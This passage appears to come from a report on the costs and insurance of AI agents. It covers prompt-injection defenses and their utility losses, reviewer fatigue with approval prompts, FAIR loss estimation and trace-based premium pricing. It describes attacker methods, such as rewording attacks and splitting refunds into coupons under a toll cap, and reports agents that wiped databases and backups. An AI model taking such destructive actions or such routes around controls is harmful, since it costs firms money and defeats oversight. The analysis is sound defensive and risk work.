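With no hints, the acting agent never learned what the bug was. Utility and attack success both tended to rise with the character budget for hints, because longer hints carried more useful information but also gave an attacker more room. Hu and colleagues then built a stronger attack that took full control of the Explore Agent. It succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%), even with a 100-character budget and a detector checking each hint.

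### Filters and the price of dropped text

The two scanners in the table reduced benign utility by 20 points or more. Scanners raise false alarms and may remove text the task needs. Training a model to ignore embedded instructions can also reduce utility, and a test that counts only successful attacks will not detect the loss.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SecFid to expose the problem. In one example, a model must list the universities in a document into which someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as data adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores the question leaves Stanford out. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not carry out the inserted instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it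 does not ignore the inserted text.

None of the 48 configurations of models and defenses tested on 1,168 examples scored high on both security and fidelity. The configuration with the best fidelity, 96.5%, had only 47.8% security. The two most secure configurations reached 99.3% security, but their fidelity was 71.0% and 73.9%. In a further test of 252 tasks with tools, three leading commercial models resisted every attack, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%.

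Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a passage has probability α of being an attack. Keeping it has an expected cost of αC_sec, where C_sec is the cost of a hijack. Dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid, where C_fid is the cost of losing legitimate text. The system should drop the passage if

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If a translation agency loses $400 from a missing sentence and $100 from a hijack, it should keep any sentence with less than an 80% chance of being an attack. The same filter setting would not suit a firm with a payment agent that loses $10 from missing text and $2,000 from a hijack, which should drop any text with more than about a 0.5% chance of being an attack. As with permissions, insurance can change the choice. If an insurer bore 80% of the second firm's hijack losses, the firm's threshold would rise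 to about 2.4%, and it would let more suspicious text through.

The formula covers only systems that either keep a passage or drop it, but a better system might keep the text and refuse to obey it. Hermon and colleagues provide evidence that training can move models in that direction. They retrained a defended model to process suspicious text rather than ignore it. On document editing, which the training had not covered, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed fewer than 1% of the injected instructions.

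A defense can also reduce performance on work that contains no suspicious text. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) examined SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to ignore injected instructions. On a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, SecAlign cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 56% to 16%, though the score did not fall without the examples. With the paper's own method, which reduces how much parts of the model attend to untrusted text, the model scored 55% on the same test. The best adaptive attack succeeded 1% of the time against this method and 82% of the time against SecAlign.

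### What human approval costs and catches

Human approval can stop any harmful action that the reviewer recognizes, but it delays every other action that needs approval. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, and people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, the median decision took 38.6 seconds, and they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%.

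If reviewers' time costs a hypothetical $40 an hour, the log adds about $0.25 to the cost of each decision. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, the firm spends roughly $250 more for each unsafe request. With the log, reviewers approve 22.5 fewer of every 100 unsafe requests, so preventing one such approval costs about $1,100. That excludes the cost of the extra legitimate requests reviewers refuse.

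People also pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that reviewer. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

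In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Some people stop reviewing altogether. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval.

The fewer errors reviewers catch, the more an error must cost before review is worthwhile. The earlier threshold of $50 per error, for an agent that is right 95% of the time, assumed that $2 reviews left only 1% of actions wrong. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the errors, about 4.3% of actions remain wrong, and review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about $290. If they catch 5%, the threshold is $800.

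In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that letting people set standing rules in advance helped little. The 113 participants supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it did not reliably save time once setup time was included. The share of unrequested activity blocked was also 20 percentage points lower with rules than when participants reviewed each action. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved most of the agent's requests.

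A firm can measure how well its reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, to see which reviewers notice. If reviewers approve everything without checking it, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

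### From lost tasks to dollars

A fall in benign utility becomes a sum of money once the firm knows what a failed task costs. That is usually the cost of having an employee do the work, plus the time it takes to notice the failure. If nobody does the work, it is the lost profit. For a firm with N tasks a year, the yearly cost of a restriction is

N × Σ wₖ(uₖ − uₖ′)sₖ + extra computing

Here wₖ is the share of tasks of type k, uₖ and uₖ′ are the completion rates without and with the restriction, and sₖ is the cost of a failure. The total should also include any extra review time.

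Restricting an agent can raise its computing costs severalfold. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the undefended agent used 0.82 million tokens, AgentSys 3.25 million and CaMeL 6.09 million. Twin Agent roughly doubled the cost per task at its smaller hint budgets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Task Shield, a defense that uses another model to check the agent's steps, tripled the running time. Progent ran faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused tasks early.

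Suppose each of the shop's 200,000 requests costs $5 for an employee to handle and $0.05 in computing for the agent. If AgentSys lowers completion by 9.88 points, as it did with GPT-5.1, employees must handle 19,760 more requests, which costs $98,800. Quadrupled computing adds $30,000. The attack success rate falls by 3.51 points, so the defense pays for itself only if the number of attempted attacks in a year, times the loss from a successful one, exceeds about $3.7 million. A hundred attempts would be enough if each successful attack caused a $37,000 loss. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys did not reduce benign utility and cut attack success by almost 30 points, so a hundred attempts would justify it at a loss of about $1,000 per successful attack.

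The benchmark percentage is the weak point in such a calculation. Wen and colleagues' overall scores weight four groups of tasks equally, although the groups contain between 16 and 40 tasks. By that measure, AgentSys slightly improves benign utility on GPT-4o-mini. If every task counts equally, it does slightly worse than the undefended agent, completing 64 of the 97 tasks rather than 66. AgentSys also lowered completion of office tasks from 82.5% to 67.5% while raising completion of travel tasks from 55% to 70%. A firm that uses its agent for mail and calendars could therefore lose completed work even though the overall score rises.

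Some failures are also more serious than others, though a benchmark counts each as one failed task. If an agent refuses a refund request, an employee can take over within minutes, but if it silently drops a clause from a translated contract, nobody may notice until there is a dispute.

A firm can get a better estimate by replaying its own past tasks in a test environment, with and without the restriction, and recording the results for each type of work. A completion rate of about two thirds, measured on 97 tasks, has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, nearly as large as the loss AgentSys caused with GPT-5.1. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about three points.

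## Estimating how often agents cause losses and how large they are

A firm can measure within weeks how much an agent saves and how much work a restriction prevents. Losses are harder to estimate because most firms have had few or none. Firms can't use insurers' records instead because, as Xu and colleagues note, histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist. A firm therefore has to break its estimate into parts that it can measure or judge separately.

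Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the standard method for estimating how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, published by the industry consortium The Open Group, defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss".

### From a scenario to a range of yearly losses

An analyst using FAIR starts by describing one way to lose money. It can be an attack, such as "an attacker emails the shop's agent and gets a false refund", or an error, such as "the agent deletes order records by mistake". The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* advises analysts to analyze different kinds of scenario separately, because false refunds and deleted records differ in frequency and cost.

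The yearly frequency of losses from attacks is the number of attempts per year times the probability that an attempt causes a loss, which FAIR calls vulnerability. For errors, it is the number of tasks per year times the rate of harmful errors. The size of a loss includes direct costs, such as restoring data, and the cost of any customer lawsuits or regulatory fines that follow. For AI that a firm buys from a vendor, the FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* also counts revenue lost during downtime and the engineering time needed to replace a compromised model.

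The analyst states each quantity as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. To check a range, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

Suppose the shop's analyst is 90% sure that a successful attack costs between $1,500 and $50,000. Small losses are more common than large ones, so the analyst might choose a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. The median loss is then about $8,700 and the average about $15,300, well below the midpoint of the range.

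A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of incidents and a cost for each. It repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The average loss across all the simulated years is the expected loss, and the average across the worst 5% of years is CVaR95.

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the FAIR method, extends it to AI under the name FAIR-AIR in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. Under this approach, a firm identifies where its AI risk comes from, writes scenarios, quantifies them, chooses how to treat the risks and makes a decision. One sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information to a chatbot in the next year at a cost of $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000.

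The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies these steps to an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security problems. It assumes that 0.5% of scans produce a damaging email, each costing $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements, and puts the total at $6 million to $12 million a year. But 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 emails a day, not the 2.5 a week that the article uses. At the daily rate, the loss would be $46 million to $228 million a year.

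That total is hard to believe, probably because the calculation leaves out the share of failures that lead to a serious loss. Most recipients of a badly worded email will complain or ignore it, and few will sue. Counting every failure as a serious loss produces an enormous total even when the error rate is small.

### From a test result to money

Suppose a firm's agent receives 2,000 hostile messages a year. In tests, 1% of such messages succeed in taking over the agent. A tenth of the successful ones reach something valuable, and each of those costs the firm $15,000. The expected loss is

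2,000 × 1% × 10% × $15,000 = $30,000 a year

If 10% of the messages succeed, the expected loss is $300,000. The test measures only the success rate, which is one of the four numbers in the estimate. The firm can estimate the number of messages from its mail logs and the cost from its own accounts or other firms' losses. How often a hijacked agent reaches something valuable depends largely on the agent's permissions, and the firm can measure this by planting fake customer records and counting how often the agent gets to them.

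At the 1% success rate, the firm averages two costly incidents a year. If incidents occur independently, about one year in seven has none and about one in nineteen has five or more. CVaR95 is then about $82,000, even though every incident costs the same. Uncertainty about the success rate matters more. A firm that considers 1% and 10% equally likely has an expected loss of $165,000.

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which tends to make the measured success rate too low. In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defense, so it depends on who is attacking. Real attackers can see what failed, reword it and try again, but a fixed list doesn't include those later attempts. Rewording raised attack success against AgentSys from 0.78% to 2.06%, an increase that would raise the expected loss in the example above from $23,400 to $61,800.

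Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The FAIR Institute's article on agents puts vulnerability to targeted prompt injection near 100% when an agent has all three properties in Meta's rule of two and nobody checks its actions. That estimate is far too high for a single message to a well-defended model, but reasonable for a determined attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

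A firm can allow for this by making a separate estimate for each group of attackers. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 messages copy well-known attacks and succeed 0.5% of the time, while 100 come from people who have studied the firm and succeed 20% of the time. A test using only well-known attacks would predict 10 successes a year, but the firm would suffer about 30, two thirds of them from those 100 messages. The skilled attackers are probably also better at finding something valuable, so their share of the losses would be even larger.

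Tests can also overstate the risk. Professional testers may know more about the system than an outsider could, and the firm's other defenses may block attacks that succeed in the test. A success rate is therefore of little use unless the firm knows how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the system.

### Averages and bad years

Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each year of losing $1 million through its agent and a 1% chance of losing $20 million. In the other 95% of years it loses nothing. The expected loss is

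4% × $1 million + 1% × $20 million = $240,000

The two losses together make up exactly the worst 5% of years, so

CVaR95 = $240,000 / 5% = $4.8 million

According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), an analyst can report the average loss, the most likely loss, or the probability of exceeding a given loss. Here the most likely loss is zero, and a manager who saw only that figure or the average might decide the firm could easily absorb the risk. Charging 10% of CVaR95, as the shop did earlier, would add $480,000, which is twice the expected loss.

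The distinction also affects which safeguard is worth buying. Halving the chance of the $1 million loss cuts the average annual loss by $20,000 and lowers CVaR95 to $4.4 million. Capping the larger loss at $5 million, perhaps by giving the agent access to fewer customer records, cuts the average annual loss by $150,000 and lowers CVaR95 to $1.8 million.

The rare loss is also the hardest to estimate. If its true annual probability were 2% rather than 1%, the expected loss would be $440,000. Even twenty years without such a loss would hardly help a firm determine which probability was right, because the chance of going that long without one is 82% at 1% and 67% at 2%.

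The Open Group advises analysts to avoid speculative, highly improbable scenarios. This keeps the work manageable, but a firm that therefore dropped the $20 million scenario would estimate its expected loss at $40,000 and its CVaR95 at $800,000. FAIR also assumes that its risk factors are independent, so a simulation will understate losses in bad years if incidents cluster.

### What losses have cost so far

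Several agents have destroyed valuable data by mistake. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and reports that the agent also deleted the backups. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Another agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

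Public accounts of such incidents usually describe what the agent destroyed but seldom estimate the loss in money. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays an exception from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's agent was reconciling accounts when its formatting tool failed on a corrupted record. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 each, not counting the cost of the live transactions the agent disrupted. An automatic spending limit of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, probably in little more than a minute.

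Collections of incidents don't establish how often agents cause losses or how large those losses are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, classified 357 public AI incidents by type and severity. But a severity rating doesn't give a firm a dollar amount to put in a simulation, and a count of incidents gives a frequency only if someone also knows how many agents were running without trouble. Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public.

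Kenneally's results show why a firm shouldn't simply reuse its cyber loss estimates for agents. In 329 of the 357 cases (92%), no standard cyber control, such as multifactor login or software patching, would plausibly have prevented or much reduced the harm. A firm's good record against hackers may therefore be a poor guide to how often its agent will make a costly mistake. But her sample covers AI systems of all kinds, not just agents, and her company benefits if insurers find their existing evidence inadequate.

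Evidence about ordinary cyber losses is much better than evidence about losses caused by agents, and a firm can use it to estimate what a data leak or an outage would cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyzes US insurance claims. *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) covers the insurer Coalition's claims, and *Chubb* (Insurance Journal, 2026) covers those of its competitor Chubb. IBM sponsors a yearly study of organizations that have suffered data breaches (IBM, 2026).

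| Source | Losses covered | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 38,181 paid claims, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000; 10% above $920,000; 2.5% above $5 million |
| Risk & Insurance, on Coalition | Claims from over 100,000 policyholders, 2025 | Average $116,000 |
| Insurance Journal, on Chubb | US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Average about $4.4 million |
| IBM | 602 breached organizations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Average $4.99 million |

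IBM's average is 43 times Coalition's, partly because the two count different things. Detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63% of IBM's figure, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Insurance claims leave out reputational damage and any other loss the policy doesn't cover. Losses also rise with firm size. In Verizon's data, the median is about $38,000 for firms with less than $25 million in revenue and $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. A small firm that used IBM's average in its simulation would probably reject agents that are worth using.

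Verizon calls its figures a minimum because they omit uninsured losses and may count losses only up to a policy's limit. But they also exclude about 31,500 claims with no recorded payment, many presumably for losses smaller than the deductible, so the median for all incidents could be lower than $83,000.

These claims also show that the choice of curve can understate losses in a bad year. A lognormal curve through Verizon's median and its 10% mark has an average of about $480,000 and puts 2.5% of losses above $3.3 million, but in the actual data 2.5% exceed $5 million. Verizon withholds the average but says it is seven figures, at least twice the curve's average. An analyst who fits a lognormal curve to typical losses should check its tail against the largest known losses.

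None of these sources reports losses caused by agents separately. More than 20% of the organizations in IBM's study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but the most common causes were weaknesses in the surrounding software and badly configured cloud systems. IBM also gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which the attacker used AI, but this doesn't estimate what a firm would lose if its own agent went wrong. Verizon's data on business interruption is a closer comparison for a deleted database. The median loss was about $90,000, and 2.5% of losses were near $5 million or above.

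Coalition's data also provide a check on frequency. Its policyholders made claims at a rate of 1.54% a year, which at $116,000 each comes to about $1,800 per policyholder. If a firm's simulation gives an expected loss of $300,000 from one agent, the firm should explain why that is so much more than the average policyholder's claims for all cyber incidents. The firm may be much larger than the average policyholder, or most of its losses may be too small to claim for. If it can't explain the difference, one of the simulation's inputs is probably wrong.

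### Tests as a substitute for claims records

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. Because there are few claims involving agents, Trout and colleagues propose using performance test scores as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated break-ins. They recommend ordinary performance tests and red teaming, in which specialists attack the system as a criminal would. In some cases they also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. A chaos test with a corrupted record could have revealed the $50,000 loop before the agent was deployed.

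Tests can provide evidence about rare failures much faster than experience can. If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, a firm can be 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of attack is below about 1%. A year without a successful attack only shows, with the same confidence, that the average is below about three a year. A firm can also test the agent it plans to use, with its own tools and permissions, whereas an insurer's claims data would come from many different agents.

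The main objection is that agents change too quickly for any loss record to stay relevant. Trout and colleagues themselves say that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, and that actuarial models will lag behind. If that pace continued for three years, agents could complete tasks about 500 times longer, so the oldest claims in a three-year record would come from agents doing very different work. They also argue that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability and that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. If so, past losses may understate future ones.

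Changes to a model are a bigger problem for claims records than for tests, because a firm can repeat a test after each change but has to wait years for new claims. Still, a test result can go out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model, the firm adds a tool or someone invents a new attack. A score that an insurer collects only at annual renewal would have much the same problem as a claims record.

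Tests also cannot show how much a successful attack will cost. Insurance claims can still help estimate that, because notifying customers of a leak costs about the same whichever model caused it. The most defensible estimate therefore takes the success rate from recent tests, the number of attempts from the firm's logs, and the size of the loss from similar firms' claims. The firm should increase the loss figure if its agent can access more than the systems in those claims could.

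Nobody can yet check whether firms with better test scores lose less money, because the claims data needed to do so are missing. Trout works for a company that insures agents and has a commercial interest in treating scores as adequate evidence, although the study's co-authors also include researchers at universities and AI developers.

A firm can at least check its own forecasts. If it estimates 90% ranges for twenty quantities, such as the number of hostile messages, wrong refunds or hours of downtime next year, about eighteen of the ranges should contain the true value. If only twelve do, its ranges are too narrow, and its simulation probably understates the bad years too.

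## Pricing the risk of a single task or action

A vendor or insurer that covers a popular agent has to set prices for many firms at once. The risk depends on what each firm lets the agent do. A model that can do almost no harm with read access to a set of manuals could ruin a firm that let it run a payments system. One price for every firm is the simplest choice, but it ignores this difference.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated market in which four types of task are equally common. They assumed the figures rather than taking them from insurance records.

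| Type of task | Chance of failure | Average loss from a failure | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 |

An insurer that charged the average expected loss of $19,900 for every task would overcharge document work by $19,600 and undercharge financial work by $55,300. Firms with document work would stop buying, and the average for the rest would rise to about $26,500. It would reach about $39,000 once firms with web and support work left too. Eventually only firms with financial work would remain, and they would pay $75,200 per task.

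Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task separately, based on the customer, the type of task and the trace, which is the log of the agent's tool calls and messages. They call this trace-economic underwriting. Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure and at what price.

### From a log to a premium

Software first sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It follows fixed rules instead of asking another language model, so the customer and the insurer can both check the result. It then gives each action five scores:

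- Irreversibility is 0 for reading, 0.10 for editing a file whose earlier versions are saved, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for permanent deletion.
- Blast radius reflects how many files, records or outside parties the action affects.
- Uncertainty is higher if the agent might choose a different action when asked again.
- Timing reflects how far the agent is through the task.
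- Attribution reflects how clearly the log would show that the action caused a loss.

The risk of one action is

r = i × (w₁b + w₂u + w₃t + w₄c)

where i is irreversibility, b, u, t and c are the other four scores, and the weights depend on the type of work. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing has a risk of zero, however uncertain the agent is.

In one example, a coding agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then converts a live database without a trial run. Of its ten actions, only two change anything. The edit to the program scores 0.08. The conversion scores

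0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The score for the whole task, R, is 60% of the average risk across all actions plus 40% of the average risk among the riskiest fifth. The probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)), which gives 22% in the example. Multiplying that probability by a loss of $29,200 gives an expected loss of $6,453.

An insurer would pay only part of such a loss. The expected claim is

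p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of failure, S the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit and ρ the share the customer agrees to keep. The factor v lowers the claim if the log is weak evidence that the agent caused the loss. Poor logs can therefore make the insurance cheaper, but only because the insurer expects to pay less of the same loss and the customer bears more of it.

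The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95

with θ = 0.05 as a general margin and λ = 0.3 as the charge for the worst 5% of cases. With $50 for administration, Xu and colleagues get a premium of $12,324 for the database task.

That figure contains two mistakes that nearly cancel out. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the calculation uses only the riskiest one. Counting both lowers the probability of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The example also puts CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, at $18,327. Because failure occurs in more than 5% of cases, all of those worst cases are failures, so CVaR95 must be at least $29,200. With both corrections, the premium is about $12,800.

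A more serious weakness is that harmless actions dilute the score. If the agent had read ten more files and the other scores had stayed the same, the estimated probability of failure would have fallen from 13% to 8%, even though the conversion would have been just as dangerous.

The same formula can price a year of an agent's work. The firm in the previous section with an expected loss of $240,000 and a CVaR95 of $4.8 million would pay

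1.05 × $240,000 + 0.3 × $4.8 million = $1,692,000

This premium is seven times the expected loss, and 85% of it is the charge for bad years. Capping the firm's largest loss at $5 million instead of $20 million would reduce the premium to $634,500, so an insurer using this formula would give the firm a strong reason to limit its agent's access.

An insurer with many customers could charge less, because the customers' bad years would seldom coincide. If it covered 1,000 such firms with independent losses, the average loss per firm in the worst 5% of years would be about $380,000. The formula then gives a premium of about $370,000 per firm. The saving would shrink if one faulty model update could affect many of the firms at once.

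### When a review pays

Under the rule given earlier, a review is worthwhile if it is likely to lower the expected claim by at least the extra cost of the review. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $20 for read-only work, $45 for customer support, $80 for coding and $220 for finance. The database task has a corrected expected loss of $3,800, so an $80 review would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by just over 2%. Software can apply the rule while the agent is working, because the scores are based only on the actions so far and the one the agent proposes next.

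The rule includes only what the insurer would pay. If every possible loss from a task is below the deductible, the expected claim is zero and the rule never requires a review, even though the customer would bear the whole loss. A firm using the rule for itself should include its own losses as well.

### How far the results depend on assumptions

In 25,000 simulated tasks, charging one price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, while pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. However, the simulation gave each task a hidden probability of failure and created the trace's risk scores mostly by adding small random errors to that probability. It calculated the expected loss by multiplying the same probability by the average loss for that type of task. The $569 error therefore shows only that the method could recover the expected loss when the trace already contained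 a close estimate of the probability used to calculate it.

Much of the improvement is also possible without a trace, because charging a separate price for each type of task would remove every overcharge in the table above. Those overcharges are as large as they are because a failed financial task is assumed to cost $501,000 on average. That assumption is based on a few public disasters, such as the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million in 2012.

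Real logs are much less informative than the simulated ones. Xu and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 runs by coding agents and got an AUC of 0.637. Given one failed run and one successful run picked at random, the model would rate the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. The task score R, which the premium depends on, reached only 0.548 by itself. Converting R into a probability leaves the order of the runs unchanged, so the model's higher AUC must come from something other than R. The test also measured whether the agent completed its task, and many failed tasks cost nobody any money.

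No dollar losses exist for these runs, so Xu and colleagues assigned 1,000 runs to invented customers and used their own rules to calculate each loss from the customer's assets and the trace. For coding customers, pricing from traces cut the error from $4,067 to $271. But the prices and losses came from much the same rules, so the error was likely to be low whether or not the rules were right.

An expert checked the labels on 300 of the runs and accepted 295 unchanged. However, the expert was reviewing suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch. The expert found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts.

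The most useful result is that the review rule would have reduced CVaR95 more than reviewing every run that used a dangerous type of tool, with fewer reviews. On the 1,000 coding runs, the rule would have cut CVaR95 by 72%, from about $11,000 to $3,069, with 18.8% of runs reviewed. Reviewing by tool type would have cut it only to $5,018, with 25.7% reviewed. Nobody reviewed the runs, so the calculation assumes that a review prevents a set share of the loss, and people may prevent much less. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers prevented the same share of losses, CVaR95 could fall by at most 13.6%.

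In a simulated market, premiums set with λ = 0.3 covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. A large pool of independent customers who each pay more than their expected loss should rarely run short, so the loss estimates behind the premiums were probably too low.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

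Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent from its traces only if the agent has a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable work. They support this with a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reduction in squared pricing error from using traces is at least

Δ − K√((d log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

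Δ is the reduction an insurer would get with unlimited data. The rest of the expression is a penalty for having data from only n past tasks. K grows with the largest possible claim, and d is the number of measurements needed to describe a trace. Traces are guaranteed to help, at the chosen probability, only when n is large enough to make the penalty smaller than Δ.

A role limits d to the number of measurements per action times the maximum number of actions. With five measurements per action and at most ten actions, d is at most 50. With 200 actions, it could be 1,000, and the insurer would need roughly 20 times as many past tasks. If an agent may do anything for any length of time, d has no limit, so no number of past tasks is enough to guarantee an improvement.

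The theorem shows when traces are sure to help. They might still help when that guarantee fails, so the theorem does not prove that such an agent is impossible to price. Xu and colleagues accept that software could compress any trace into a fixed number of measurements. The theorem also assumes that past and future tasks are independent and come from the same distribution, an assumption that a new model version or a new kind of attack would break. It gives no value for K, so insurers cannot use it to work out how many tasks they need.

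The better argument for defined roles is that they help insurers judge claims and price risk. If a policy covers a shop's agent for issuing refunds, the insurer can tell whether a loss came from that work. If the shop later lets the same agent negotiate with suppliers, the insurer can learn little about the new risk from the agent's refund logs and should set a new price.

### Charging each action against a reserve

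*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing individual actions instead of whole tasks. The firm gives its agent a risk budget, called a reserve. Each risky action deducts an amount called a toll, and software blocks the action if the reserve is too small to cover it. The elastic permissions described earlier also draw on a budget, but the agent spends that budget on access rather than on each action.

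The toll is a cautious estimate of how much more the firm could lose from the action than from a safer substitute. The contract fixes the substitute for each class of action:

| Class of action | What happens if the reserve is too small |
|---|---|
| Reading, adding a record, or a payment below a set cap | The action goes ahead anyway, because it has no toll |
| Changing a record | The software shows the change without making it |
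| Irreversible deletion | The software only logs the proposal |
| Payment above the cap | The software drafts the payment for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outside party | The software passes the decision to a person |

Suppose an agent with a reserve of 500 units proposes a $500 refund, which is above the cap. In Chen's example, the toll is 1.5 times the amount above $50:

1.5 × ($500 − $50) = 675

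The toll exceeds the reserve, so the agent's refund becomes a draft for an employee to approve. If the reserve were 1,000 units, the software would set aside 675 of them and issue a signed token that authorizes only this refund. Before paying, it would check that the relevant records had not changed. The model never holds the payment credentials, so an attacker who manipulates it still needs the reserve to cover the refund's toll. The software does not return the 675 units to the reserve, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

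An attacker could instead ask for ten $50 coupons. Each coupon is small enough to have no toll, so in Chen's first version the agent gave away the full $500. The revised version calculates the toll for the whole set before paying any of it, and the ten coupons become a draft, as the refund did. Adding each coupon to the customer's earlier payments before calculating its toll would not be enough. The first coupon would have no toll and each later one would have a toll of 75 units, so a reserve of 500 units would still let seven through.

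This protection applies only within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, here one customer's dealings with one merchant over a set period. A thief with 100 customer accounts could still collect $5,000 in coupons without a toll. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that resistance to this kind of splitting depends on where the firm draws the boundary.

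If each toll is very likely to cover the loss from its action, total losses will probably stay within the total set aside. The chance that at least one toll falls short is at most the sum of the chances for each action. To keep that sum to 5% across 100 actions, a firm can let each toll fall short only 0.05% of the time. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it would need records of about 6,000 comparable actions without a shortfall, and few firms will have that many for their riskiest actions.

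The authority frontier shows how much an agent may do at each size of reserve. Chen calculated one for a simulated refund desk with five cases. The losses include the cost of wrongly refusing customers, and the share of actions allowed is weighted so that riskier actions count for more.

| Reserve | Share of authority allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 20% | $13 |
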